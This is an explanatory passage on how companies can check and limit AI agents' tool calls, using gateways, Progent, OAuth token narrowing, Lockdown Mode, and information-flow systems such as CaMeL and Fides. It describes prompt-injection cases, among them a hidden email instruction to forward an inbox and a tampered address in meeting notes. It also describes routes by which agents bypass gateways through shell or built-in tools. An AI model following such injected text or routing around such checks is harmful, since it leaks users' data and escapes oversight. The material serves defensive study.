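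Step 6 matters because an agent can change its plan between an approval and the call itself. Wu, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, require the check to cover the finished action with its final inputs, not an earlier plan or request. An approval then grants a single-use permission. Missing, expired or contradictory evidence never counts in favour of an action. In each of 100 trials of their sample money-transfer program, 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same permission led to exactly one transfer. Wu and colleagues, who work for a security company, say the tests don't show that the program is ready for real use.

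### Two calls of the office assistant

With only the company's one rule, step 5 would make the assistant ask even before looking up a free hour. So the company adds a second rule, which lets the assistant read and create things. Two calls then go through the steps as follows.

| Step | Meeting with Dana | New workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Call | `create_event`, Tuesday at three, with a colleague and Dana as guests | `run_workflow`, with "Friday update" as the workflow |
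| Labels | creates a meeting; sends an invitation to every guest; reaches an outsider, because Dana isn't on the staff list | none, because a colleague added the workflow yesterday |
| Matching rules | "allow creating" and "ask before reaching an outsider" | none |
| Decision | ask | ask |

Only the guest list shows that the first call reaches an outsider. If the manager removes Dana, the tool and account stay the same, but only the "allow" rule matches, so the assistant creates the meeting without asking.

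The prompt for the workflow is less useful to the manager because it can show that nobody has labelled "Friday update", but not who will receive anything. She would do better to refuse and have the administrator open the workflow and label it, so that she doesn't get the same prompt next week. If the assistant tries to run the workflow on a Friday evening when nobody is at work, step 5 blocks it.

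### Four places for the check

A rule can be checked in the client, at a gateway between the agent and its tools, or at the service. An access token can encode part of the result, because the service refuses calls that the token doesn't cover. How much of an action is visible depends on where the check runs.

| Enforcement point | What it sees | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Client | the user's request, the conversation, and the tool and inputs of each call | calls from other clients; connections that a script or a local server opens; what the service does afterwards |
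| Gateway | the tool and inputs of every call that the company sends through it, from any client | calls that take another route; usually the user's request; what the service does afterwards |
| Access token | which service the call goes to and which scopes the user granted | with ordinary scopes, the recipient, the amount and the purpose |
| The service itself | the account, the inputs, its own records and its automatic messages | the user's request; the company's rules for the agent; actions at other services |

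The client, the calendar service and a gateway that reads whole messages can all find Dana's address in her invitation. They can cover the customer database's automatic email about a delayed order only if someone has recorded that email in a label.

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) proposes a specification for systems that check agents' actions, and compares several of these places to check them. Such a system could permit, refuse or modify an action, request approval, or postpone the decision until more information arrives. One of the places is a gateway, which is a proxy, a program that stands in for the tool servers and uses the same protocol. To connect the agent to the proxy, the company only has to change an address in the agent's settings. If the proxy breaks down, calls fail instead of going through unchecked.

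According to Errico, a protocol gateway doesn't cover direct web requests, raw database connections, local file access, shell commands, or tools that use another protocol. So if the office assistant can run scripts, a script could contact the calendar without the gateway receiving a tool call. The gateway also doesn't receive the user's original request unless the agent's software passes it on. Without that request, it can determine that Dana is an outsider but might not be able to determine whether the manager asked for the meeting.

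A check inside the agent's own software has access to the user's request and the whole conversation. According to Errico, it can also cover shell commands, files and database connections if developers add it to each of these routes. Any route they overlook is left unchecked, so Errico rates this arrangement as easier to bypass than a gateway.

A check in the operating system's kernel, the core that handles all files and connections, is the hardest of the four designs to get around. But it can detect only that a program opens a connection or writes data, which is often encrypted. It can block a known malicious address, but it can't identify an invitation or compare its guests with a staff list. AARM accepts such a check only as a second layer. At the invented company, for example, a kernel or network rule could stop the assistant's scripts from contacting the calendar directly, and the gateway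 could apply the rule about outsiders to the remaining calls.

None of this is possible with an agent that runs entirely on its maker's machines, such as ChatGPT. Errico argues that a vendor that lets customers add tools should also let them add limits. The vendor would send each proposed action to the customer's policy service and wait for an answer before acting. If the vendor doesn't offer this, Errico suggests that customers press for it and put checks on their own tools.

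Errico compares the designs by reasoning about how each one works, and the specification reports no tests of the comparison. Errico also assumes that the policy is right, and AARM can't prevent a tool from doing something other than what the call requests. Wu and colleagues' specification defines the last point at which software can still refuse an action, but they caution that whether every route to an effect passes through that point depends on how a company sets up its systems.

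### Rules on tools and their inputs

Shi, He and colleagues (2025) built and tested Progent, a system that checks the inputs to a tool call as well as the tool's name. Each rule names a tool, says whether it allows or forbids a call, and can add conditions on the inputs. "Forbid" rules take effect before "allow" rules, and Progent blocks any call that no rule matches. A blocked call can end the task, go to the user for a decision, or return an error message so the agent tries something else.

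The invented company could write part of its rule in this language:

`forbid create_event when { guests.length > 0 and not (guests[0] match ".*@company.example") }, fallback request user inspection`

This rule covers the first guest. Similar rules would cover the others, and an "allow" rule could limit meetings to, say, ten guests so that the company needs only a limited number of rules. But the conditions can refer only to the call's own inputs, so the company would still have to require approval for every `reply_to_ticket` call.

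In the tests, a language model wrote the rules for each task from the user's request and updated them as the agent gathered more information. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, the rules allow only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted on Slack, so the model proposes permission to read mail and post to Slack. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If the agent tries to follow it, Progent blocks the call to `send_email` because no rule allows it.

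The weak point is the model that proposes the new rules, because it reads the same untrusted text as the agent. Progent compares the old rules P with the proposed rules P′ under this condition:

**A(P′) ⊆ A(P)**

Progent applies a rule update at once if the new rules allow no calls that the old ones didn't. Otherwise the update needs approval. An SMT solver, a program that can work out whether a logical statement holds for every possible input, compares the old and new rules. In the tests, only 6% of updates needed approval.

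Shi and colleagues ran Progent on AgentDojo, a set of banking, travel, chat and office tasks in which some of the text the agent reads contains an attacker's instructions. With GPT-4o as the model, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On another test set, ASB, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. Rules written from the user's request alone, without later updates, reduced the AgentDojo figure to 2.5%. For these results, they assumed a careless user who approves every extension of the rules. When a person reviewed the rules and each extension, no attack succeeded.

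One comparison on AgentDojo was between Progent and a defence that restricted tools but not their inputs. The defence had a model choose the tools for each task and removed all the others. It let more attacks through than Progent and prevented more legitimate work. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the defence ignoring inputs, which meant it had to block a tool completely or allow every use of it.

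The tests measure resistance to hidden instructions, not how completely a standing rule covers a set of connected apps. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that people make mistakes when they write them. It adds that malicious text might lead the update step to loosen the rules. The comparison of P and P′ answers this second objection only if whoever approves extensions rejects the bad ones. On ASB, most of the failures involved malicious tools with names and descriptions much like those of legitimate ones, and a hurried person might well approve such tools.

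Progent also shows that a check's coverage depends on where it runs. Developers can build the check into the agent's software, where it covers all tools. A user who can't change that software can send the agent's traffic through a Progent proxy, but the proxy misses built-in tools that don't use MCP. For the office assistant, the proxy would check `create_event` but miss `send_email`, the reverse of the company's original gap.

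### A policy on a separate machine

Rules that sit on the agent's machine are open to tampering if someone hijacks the agent. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, describes a gateway that keeps the policy on another machine, to which the agent has no credentials. Users sign each message with a secret key, so the gateway can confirm who is asking without relying on text in the conversation. It then checks three things:

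- whether this user's role permits the tool, with refusal as the default
- whether the inputs respect the limits on file paths, web addresses, recipients and amounts of data
- whether the user has exceeded a limit on the number of calls

The company could list its staff addresses as permitted recipients, which comes close to the rule about outsiders. But the gateway returns only "allow" or "deny", so the company would have to turn "ask" into a refusal or add its own approval step.

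Kodathala first tried eight attack scenarios on 15 models without the gateway. One model refused all eight attacks, and the most expensive model refused half. Among the models that completed every scenario, the lowest refusal rate was 38%. With the gateway, no attack reached a tool. Kodathala concedes that this follows from the set-up, because the policy denied the dangerous tools to the person making the request. The result is still useful because it no longer depended on the choice of model.

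Kodathala tested a gateway on AgentDojo's banking tasks with a policy that allowed payments only to known payees. It blocked all seven harmful calls that the two models attempted, but it also blocked one legitimate payment to a new payee, and the share of tasks the models completed when not under attack fell from 100% to 80%. No attack on either model had succeeded without the gateway, so on this test it was a net loss for at least one of them, as Kodathala acknowledges. A company that lets an agent email only a fixed list of customers should expect legitimate replies to be blocked whenever a new customer writes.

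Kodathala also tried the gateway with two existing agent programs, leaving their built-in shell, file and web tools switched on. The model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action without going through the gateway, which is the gap on Errico's list. Kodathala offers three remedies. A small program can check the agent's settings for overlapping tools and raise an alarm. The company can put the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway. The strongest remedy is to keep all passwords and tokens on the gateway, which adds them to a call only after approving it.

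The third remedy would help the invented company with scripts, because a script on the assistant's machine might still open a connection to the calendar but would have no token to present. *AI Identity* (2026) describes the same idea as a "token vault", in which the agent holds only a reference to a credential. The vault doesn't narrow what the token permits, so if the gateway wrongly approves an invitation, the calendar still receives a token that covers any guest.

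### Who wins when rules conflict

The six-step procedure applies the strictest rule, but some products and research systems don't when several people write rules. In Claude Code, bans take precedence over approval requirements, which take precedence over permissions, and a more specific rule can't override a stricter one. If the company requires approval for everything on its calendar server, a manager can't exempt the tool that looks up free hours. To exempt that tool, the company has to list the tools that need approval one by one.

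Progent uses this order within one set of rules, but ranks sets from different people by priority. If the organisation's set explicitly allows `create_event`, a stricter rule in a lower-priority set has no effect. In aiAuthZ, a policy for a particular user takes precedence over the one for the whole workspace, which makes exceptions easy. Wu and colleagues let a second policy add conditions to the main one but never remove any. This is the safest arrangement for a rule about outsiders, since nobody writing the second policy can weaken the rule by accident, but every exception has to go through whoever controls the main policy.

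### Narrower tokens

Ordinary scopes are too broad for the company's rule, as the Gmail list showed, and newer versions of OAuth don't fix this. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) notes that OAuth 2.1, the version MCP uses, handles scopes and delegation the same way as its predecessor. Separate extensions can narrow what a token permits.

Token exchange lets a program trade one token for another. *RFC 8693*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how a program requests the new token from an authorization server, including tokens for acting on someone else's behalf. In the draft text by Jones, a service that receives a token and needs to call another service behind it can obtain a new token with a narrower scope for that one call. The assistant's gateway could likewise hold the manager's broad token and send the calendar a narrow one.

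A narrower token still has to describe the limit somehow. Rich Authorization Requests supply the means. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *RFC 9396*, define a field called `authorization_details`, which can carry much more detail than the name of a scope. For the invented company, an entry might look like this:

`{"type": "calendar_event", "actions": ["create"], "guests": "staff_only"}`

With this entry in its token, the assistant could create internal meetings but not invite Dana. To invite her, it would need another token, and the authorization server could prompt the manager for approval before issuing one. This works only if the calendar service supports "staff_only", has a list of staff and checks the guests against it.

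According to *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), the standard doesn't specify how a service should describe the types of entry it accepts, so developers have to settle this among themselves. Zehavi's draft would let a client look up the types automatically and learn what was missing when a service refuses a call. Until something like it becomes a standard, the company might need a separate arrangement with each of its five connected apps.

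*Beyond OAuth* raises a more basic objection. If each entry contains exact values, such as a payment of 100 dollars to Bob, each call needs a new entry, and the user has to confirm every step again. Some values also aren't known when the user gives permission. If someone tells an agent to pay a quarter of her bank balance towards a credit card, nobody can write down the amount until the bank reports the balance.

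*Beyond OAuth* proposes that each service work out from the user's task which call to expect. For example, if the balance is 400 dollars and the card payment therefore has to be 100 dollars, the service stops a payment of 101 dollars until the user approves it. The bank signs the balance so that the agent can't alter it on the way. In tests, the system accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 harmful calls. But it assumes that the task is unambiguous and that every service has a language model that can translate it correctly.

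The objection applies less to the company's rule, "only staff as guests", because that limit doesn't change from one call to the next. One token could carry it for many meetings. *Beyond OAuth* treats rules like this separately from the permission for a particular task, and says the two can operate together. Its example is a ban on emailing outside domains without a manager's approval.

Narrowing a token's permissions can also be too slow. *AIP* (2026) points out that in OAuth only the authorization server can reduce a token's scopes, and only when it issues the token, so an agent that hands part of a job to another agent can't first remove some of its own permissions. *AIP* contrasts this with macaroons, which are tokens whose holders can add restrictions before passing them on.

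The service may also need to know that an agent is calling, because the company might want to limit the assistant without limiting the manager. Sources disagree about whether tokens provide this information. *AIP* says that an exchanged token keeps no record of who delegated what, while *AI Identity* describes tokens that name the user and the agent in separate fields, so that a service can check the whole chain of delegation. They probably differ because the token exchange standard has a field for the acting party but no consistent convention for using it across different kinds of token (McGuinness, 2026, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*). Whether the calendar can tell the assistant from the manager then depends on who set up the authorization server.

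### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

Most companies will use an existing product's settings rather than build a gateway. OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode for organisations' ChatGPT plans in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). Lockdown Mode is meant to stop hidden instructions from making ChatGPT send confidential data to an attacker. It limits web browsing to stored copies of pages and turns off deep research, file downloads and agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out longer tasks by itself.

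How Lockdown Mode treats connected apps depends on the account. In a workspace that an organisation manages, an administrator creates a Lockdown Mode role, assigns people to it and chooses which apps they can use, down to specific actions. Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically switch off every app. If a member has another role that allows something the Lockdown Mode role restricts, the restriction still applies. The connected service's own permissions also apply.

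OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a help page, advises administrators how to choose. It sorts actions by how likely they are to leak data.

| Risk | Actions in connected apps |
|---|---|
| High, not recommended | reading or writing in an app that the organisation doesn't trust; writing in a trusted app if an attacker might see the result |
| Medium, use with caution | reading in a trusted app; searching an index that administrators manage; writing in a trusted app if only trusted people can see the result |

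The table has no low-risk row because OpenAI doesn't list one. OpenAI's criterion of who can see the result is close to the invented company's rule. By this standard, posting sales totals in the staff channel is a medium risk, and inviting an outsider to a meeting is probably a high one. But the tiers are advice for people. The administrator can only switch the action itself on or off, so if `create_event` is available for internal meetings, it is also available for a meeting with Dana.

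On personal accounts and the small-business accounts that customers set up themselves, Lockdown Mode instead blocks write actions in apps and live access to outside services when they conflict with its protections. Some features, such as the one for personal finances, are unavailable. This is closer to a rule about effects, but OpenAI decides which actions conflict, and the help page doesn't list those actions. The user can also turn the mode off for a single chat.

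ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which has its own internet setting with a list of permitted domains and types of web request. Locking down ChatGPT therefore doesn't give an organisation's confidential files the same protection in Codex. The limits of GitHub's Copilot firewall and Claude Code's sandbox leave similar gaps within a single product.

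OpenAI introduced "Elevated Risk" labels at the same time for certain features in ChatGPT, Codex and its browser, Atlas. The labels describe the risks of turning those features on but don't restrict anything.

### Claude Code's rules for MCP tools

Claude Code's rules for connected apps apply to a server or a tool. Banning a whole tool also removes that tool from the list the model receives, so the model doesn't propose calls that would fail.

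A rule can also match part of a tool's name. For example, `mcp__github__get_*` allows every tool whose name begins with "get_" on a GitHub server. Whether this limits an agent to reading depends on how the publisher names its tools. If the publisher adds a tool called `get_and_send_report`, the rule allows that too.

Organisations have a further setting for apps that their members connect through Claude's website. If an administrator sets one of an app's tools to "ask", and the setting reaches the user's session, Claude Code asks before every call to that tool, even if the user has an "allow" rule or is in a mode that normally skips prompts. In a mode that never prompts, Claude Code refuses the call. For the invented company, this is a dependable way to require approval for `create_event`, though internal meetings would need approval too.

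To limit prompts to outsiders, the company needs a hook script, which can't override a ban or cancel a required approval. Anthropic describes an exception for "mods", another kind of extension that users can install. A mod can approve a call that a rule forbids or a hook has blocked if the computer has neither centrally managed settings nor a login from a Team or Enterprise plan. A company that relies on these rules should therefore manage the settings centrally.

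### Mistral, Google and Microsoft

Mistral's post *Bringing more control over your connectors* (June 2026) says that an administrator can choose which connected apps each team's workspace can use, and can turn individual tools on or off for a workspace or the whole organisation. For example, an administrator can block `delete_file` and leave the rest of the app available. Mistral also says that administrators can block anything that writes data. Since the post describes switches for individual tools, somebody probably has to work out which tools write data.

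Mistral also lets the key for an automated job be restricted to the apps that a workspace shares, which excludes the private apps of whoever created the key. Using such a key with a service account, an identity that belongs to no particular person, keeps the job from acting as the person who wrote it. The invented company has this problem with the workflow that sends a price list from a colleague's mailbox. A separate identity wouldn't stop the messages, but the company could give it fewer permissions than the colleague has.

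Google's Workspace servers request confirmation for sensitive actions. These requests depend on what an action does, so they come closer to restricting an effect than a switch for a tool does. However, Google defines which actions are sensitive.

With Microsoft 365, a company can limit an agent by choosing which Graph permissions its token carries. Each permission covers a kind of operation, like any OAuth scope.

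| Product | What people can set | What the rule attaches to | Can it single out the meeting with Dana? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Lockdown Mode, managed workspace | apps and actions for a role | app or tool | no |
| ChatGPT Lockdown Mode, personal account | the whole mode, on or off | effect, as OpenAI defines it | the user can't set this |
| Claude Code | allow, ask or ban | server or tool; a hook can look at the effect | only with a hook |
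| Mistral | apps and tools, on or off | app or tool | no |
| Google's Workspace servers | blocks on outside agents; Google adds confirmations | agent; effect, as Google defines it | not by a rule of the company's own |
| Microsoft Graph | permissions in the token | kind of operation | no |

The rules that customers can write for a connected app mostly apply to the whole app or to one of its tools. When a product responds to an effect, the vendor has usually chosen which effect. The company could work around this by making a separate tool for the effect it wants to allow. It could run a small MCP server with a tool called `create_internal_event`, which checks the guests against the staff list and rejects any outsider. In Claude Code, it would then allow that tool and require approval for the calendar's `create_event`. In a product that can only turn tools on or off, it could turn `create_event`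 off and leave meetings with outsiders to people. The staff list would then need the same care as any other label, because a supplier left on it by mistake would get invitations that nobody has approved.

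## What if several permitted actions add up to a forbidden one?

Before each call, the invented company checks that call's labels against its rules but ignores earlier calls. Suppose the shared drive holds a list of customer discounts that only the manager and Tom, a colleague in sales, may see. The assistant may read the list for the manager. It may also invite the whole staff to a meeting without asking, because no outsider receives anything. If it copies the discounts into the invitation, both calls pass the check and every employee sees the discounts. The contract for `create_event` lists who receives the description, but not where its text came from.

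### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

An attacker can exploit the same gap to steal data through tools that look harmless individually. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) argues that an agent is at risk if it has access to private data, reads content that an attacker might control, and can communicate with the outside. Language models can't reliably tell a user's instructions from a stranger's, so instructions hidden in that content can lead the agent to fetch private data and send it to the attacker.

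Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", lists 17 products with this weakness, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to Microsoft 365 Copilot in mid-2025. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. No vendor can do that for a set of tools that a user has combined from several companies.

The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol assess risk across the whole session, meaning everything the agent can use in one piece of work. Whether a tool for searching email is safe depends on what else the agent can use, and a label on the tool can't show that.

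The invented company's mailbox is enough to fail the test, because it holds private messages, accepts mail from strangers and can send mail. Willison advises people who combine tools to avoid the three-part combination entirely, but this company would then lose most of what the assistant does. The Model Context Protocol post describes milder rules, under which a client could block open-world tools once a session has accessed private data, or ask for more approvals once a tool has read untrusted content. But the assistant reads customers' tickets all day, so nearly every session would soon need the extra approvals, even for messages with nothing private in them.

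### A precedent from automation services

This problem predates AI agents. IFTTT ("if this then that") is a service that connects a trigger in one app to an action in another. Surbatovich and colleagues (2017) labelled its triggers and actions for secrecy (who may learn something) and integrity (who may have influenced it), and counted the risky combinations.

With such labels, a combination puts secrecy at risk if it passes private information to an action that more people can see, as when a rule publicly posts the name of every new file in a private folder. A combination puts integrity at risk if it lets a stranger set off something that only the owner should control, as when any incoming email unlocks a door.

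If the company's five apps offer 75 tools, they form 75 × 74 = 5,550 ordered pairs, too many to review by hand. With labels, a person judges only the 75 tools, and software compares the pairs. The company could check its stored workflows this way because their steps are fixed.

An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so a pair of labels shows only that a leak is possible. The assistant might read the discount list and then email Dana a delivery date. This pair of tools is risky, but the email contains nothing from the list. Software has to track where the data goes to tell this email from a leak.

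### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control is an established computer security technique that attaches labels to data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agents in three steps.

1. Label the data when a tool reads it. One part of the label names the people who may read the data, and another records whether the data is trusted or an outsider may have influenced it. The sensitivity labels proposed for MCP results could supply some of this.
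2. Carry the label through each step. If z is made from x and y, only people who may read both may read z:

   **readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)**

   If x or y is untrusted, so is z.
3. Check the label at the outgoing call. The call c may send data d only if everyone who might receive it is a permitted reader:

   **R(c) ⊆ readers(d)**

R(c) is the set of recipients from the effect contract. The earlier rule compared it with the staff list, while this one compares it with the label of the data. For consequential actions such as payments, a further check requires the decision to act to come from trusted data.

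Suppose the manager wants a briefing on Dana's company that combines the discount list with Dana's latest ticket. Staff wrote the list, so it is trusted, but Dana wrote the ticket.

| What the assistant does | Who may read the data | Trusted? | Check on readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| reads the discount list | manager, Tom | yes | none needed |
| reads Dana's ticket | all staff, Dana | no | none needed |
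| writes the briefing from both | manager, Tom | no | none needed |
| emails the briefing to Tom | manager, Tom | no | passes |
| invites all staff, with the briefing in the description | manager, Tom | no | fails, because most staff may not read it |
| replies to Dana with a delivery date | all staff, Dana, if the list played no part in the reply | depends on the source of the date | passes on the same condition |

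The company's original rule would have allowed the invitation, since all the guests are staff. It would still require approval for the reply to Dana, so the company needs both rules.

The condition in the last row is hard to meet. A language model works from its whole conversation, and nobody can say exactly which parts shaped a sentence, so the cautious assumption is that all of them did. Under that assumption, once the model has read the discount list, everything it writes may be shown only to the manager and Tom. Once it has read the ticket, every action it chooses counts as untrusted, including the email to Tom that the manager asked for. Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and Fides, reduce this problem by keeping data away from the model that chooses the actions.

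### CaMeL plans before it reads

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, builds on a design that Willison proposed in 2023. In that design, a privileged model has the tools but never reads outside content, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools.

This division leaves a weakness. Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains it with an example from the DeepMind researchers. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. Text in the notes can't add a new action, but it can cause the quarantined model to return a different address, so the document goes to the wrong person.

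CaMeL deals with this in four steps:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python, before anyone has opened the notes.
2. A special interpreter runs the program and calls the quarantined model wherever the program needs something from the notes.
3. The interpreter records which values came from which others, so it knows that the address came from the notes. It also attaches tags about each value's source and permitted readers.
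4. Before each tool call, it compares these tags with the policy. It can send to an address the user already trusts and ask about any other.

The DeepMind researchers write that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo, the test set on which Shi and colleagues ran Progent. But they say CaMeL doesn't fully solve prompt injection, because users have to write and maintain the policies and may tire of approval requests.

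*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent figures, though the test isn't fully independent because one of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, also worked on CaMeL. They divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents under a coordinating agent and ran 949 attacked tasks for each of five models. When every agent used CaMeL, the average share of successful attacks fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. The largest drop was with GPT-4.1, from 36.1% to 0.5%. With GPT-5.5, no attack succeeded even without CaMeL, though Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that attacks designed for that model might do better.

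On 112 tasks from another test set, AssetOpsBench, CaMeL's protection lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures happened because CaMeL settles on its program before seeing any data. If a search result shows that the task needs another step, an ordinary agent can add it, but CaMeL can only follow paths already in its program.

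These tests used CaMeL without any policies on data, so they measure the effect of separating plan from data. They don't show whether CaMeL would keep the discount list from the rest of the staff. A policy to do that would probably block some more tasks.

### Fides decides what to hide

In Microsoft's Fides, the planner (the model that chooses the actions) works one call at a time, so Fides doesn't need a complete program at the start. When a tool returns data whose label is stricter than the conversation's, Fides stores the data under a variable name and gives the planner only the name. The planner can pass that name to another tool or have a quarantined model summarise the contents. It can also open the variable, but the whole conversation then takes on the stricter label.

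A task such as "create the meeting if one of these emails asks for one" requires the planner to learn something from the emails. Fides can limit the quarantined model to answering yes or no. Costa and colleagues argue that a single yes or no is unlikely to carry an attacker's instructions, so a policy may let the planner act on it. Zhou and Zhang object that a short answer can still have large consequences. If the question is whether someone has approved a draft for release, a false "yes" can send confidential data out of the company. A yes-or-no answer is reasonable for choosing between harmless steps, but whoever answers a question about permission needs the authority to grant that permission.

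Costa and colleagues ran Fides on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without flow checks, an ordinary agent carried out 152 of the attackers' goals, and Fides let 21 attacks through. With the checks on, no attack broke the policies with either agent. So the checks provided the security, and hiding the data let the agent complete some tasks that the checks would otherwise have blocked. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

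| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Fides with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

On the office tasks, which are closest to the invented company's, the checks alone halved the completion rate and Fides regained more than half of the loss. Fides did worse than the ordinary agent on travel, where the policies already allowed most of the necessary calls and GPT-4o sometimes handled the variables badly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, Fides completed 16 percentage points more tasks on average than the ordinary agent with checks. Some of the failures were intended, because several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the payment instructions in it, which the policy forbids when an outsider might have written the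 file.

The result of zero successful attacks depends on the labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the test set used it, so no attack could arrive through data they had labelled as trusted. A company doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use. If it marks the discount list as trusted and a supplier has added comments to it, the checks will treat those comments as trusted too.

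### What later work has improved

The Microsoft group has since questioned how researchers measure the performance lost to these restrictions. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report that systems like CaMeL and Fides reduce performance on AgentDojo by up to 30%. But they point out that this figure compares a restricted agent working without human approval with an agent that has no restrictions. Many real products ask a person to approve every consequential action. Flow checks have an advantage over that approach because a call that satisfies the policy needs no approval.

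They therefore measure how many tasks an agent finishes without asking anyone, and how many approvals its completed tasks require. Their system, Prudentia, extends Fides by showing the planner the labels and policies, so the planner can look for a way to do the task without breaking the policies. It also lets the planner ask the user to vouch for a piece of data. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions.

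| With the model o3-mini | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with flow checks | 35.5% |
| Fides | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

With another model, o4-mini, Prudentia needed about 19 approvals, compared with 37 for Fides, and completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). This reduction in approvals depends on careful users. Someone who vouches for an email with a hidden eleventh item also approves that item. In their tests, Kolluri and colleagues assume that people reject malicious actions. They chose not to offer an equivalent shortcut for confidential data, because who may receive it depends on the case.

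Prudentia's policy for outgoing messages is also looser than the one in the briefing example. It allows a call if every recipient is a permitted reader or if the decision to send came from trusted data. If the manager asked for the briefing to go to all staff, Prudentia could send it as her deliberate choice. A company that wants to catch the manager's own mistakes has to require both conditions.

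Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent delegates work to another, even if each uses CaMeL correctly. The first agent puts data from a tool into its request to the second. The second treats everything in the request as its user's instructions, so it trusts any text a stranger wrote in that data. All the attacks that succeeded against CaMeL in their tests worked this way.

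The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, divides each request into an instruction and a set of data, which keeps its labels. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains output from a tool. No attack succeeded against this version, and on AssetOpsBench it lowered the completion rate by a further 3.2 points on average. The design covers agents arranged in a hierarchy, where each answers to one other agent. It would need more work to cover agents that exchange messages freely or share a memory.

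Neither Fides nor CaMeL fully controls indirect flows, in which an action reveals information without copying it. Suppose the manager says, "Invite Dana only if her company is on the discount list." The invitation contains nothing from the list, but anyone who knows the instruction can infer that Dana's company is on it. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would essentially require banning every public action after the agent has read anything private.

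Peters-Gill and colleagues credit Garby and colleagues with identifying a related fault in CaMeL's interpreter. A value can keep its "trusted" label even though it depends on an untrusted condition, and multi-CaMeL inherits the fault. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) suggests replacing Python with a simpler language made for security, in which such dependencies would be easier to find. Garby and colleagues have developed a formal language of this general kind, LLMbda. According to Zhou and Zhang, it has machine-checked proofs about how far protected inputs can affect what an observer sees.

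### A limit that several agents share

Some rules apply to a total, and labels on data don't help enforce them. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent that may buy one item. It delegates the job to two purchasing agents and allows each to buy one. Each agent keeps to its own limit, but together they can buy two.

The solution is to keep one allowance for the whole task and make every agent reserve from it before buying. A reservation succeeds only if

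**spent + reserved + requested ≤ limit**

At the start nothing is spent or reserved. Agent A requests one item, and 0 + 0 + 1 ≤ 1, so the system reserves it. Agent B then requests one, but 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, which is over the limit of one, so B can't buy anything. The system has to check the allowance and reserve the item as one indivisible step. Otherwise it could check both requests before reserving either item, and approve both.

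If a purchase times out, the shop may have completed the order without confirming it, so the system should keep the item reserved until the shop confirms what happened. If A tries again, the request should carry the same identifier, so that a shop that detects duplicates won't deliver twice. This is less dependable with agents than with ordinary software, because after a timeout an agent may split the order or try another shop, and the identifier will no longer match. If the system treats the changed order as a new request, the reservation still prevents a second purchase, because nothing is left to reserve.

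The invented company might set a combined limit of 20 outside messages a day for all its agents. It would have to keep the count somewhere that every agent's calls pass through, such as a gateway. It would also have to count recipients rather than calls, because one call to `run_workflow` can reach many customers.

### Flows inside and between the connected services

All these systems label data when a tool returns it and check the label when the agent makes another call. They can't follow the data inside the services. Costa et al. and Kolluri et al. both assume that the tools themselves are trustworthy, and they rely on code around each tool to label its results correctly.

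Suppose the assistant saves its briefing in the notes field of Dana's customer record. The database stores the text but not the label. When the assistant reads the record a week later, the text gets the usual label for customer records, which lets all staff read it, so the restriction on the discounts is lost. If the sales team's automatic email about delayed orders includes the notes field, Dana could receive the briefing without the assistant making another call.

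Data can also move between services without the agent. A colleague might set up a workflow that copies new files from the drive to the staff chat channel. The automation service would copy them with its own tokens, so no call would pass through the assistant's client or the company's gateway.

The company can reduce the first risk by treating anything saved in an app as disclosed to everyone who can read it there or might receive it automatically. R(c) for a change to Dana's notes would then include all staff and Dana, so the briefing would fail the check before it reached the database. For workflows between services, the company can compare the labels of each trigger and action in advance, as in the IFTTT study. Neither measure covers a copy that a service makes without telling its customers.

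## Do the rules that people set hold in use?

The invented company's rule requires the assistant to ask the manager, so even a perfect check only ensures that it asks. The manager's answer then determines whether Dana gets an unwanted invitation. If the manager once clicked "always allow", the outcome depends on what that permission covered.

### A simulated day with seven unwanted actions

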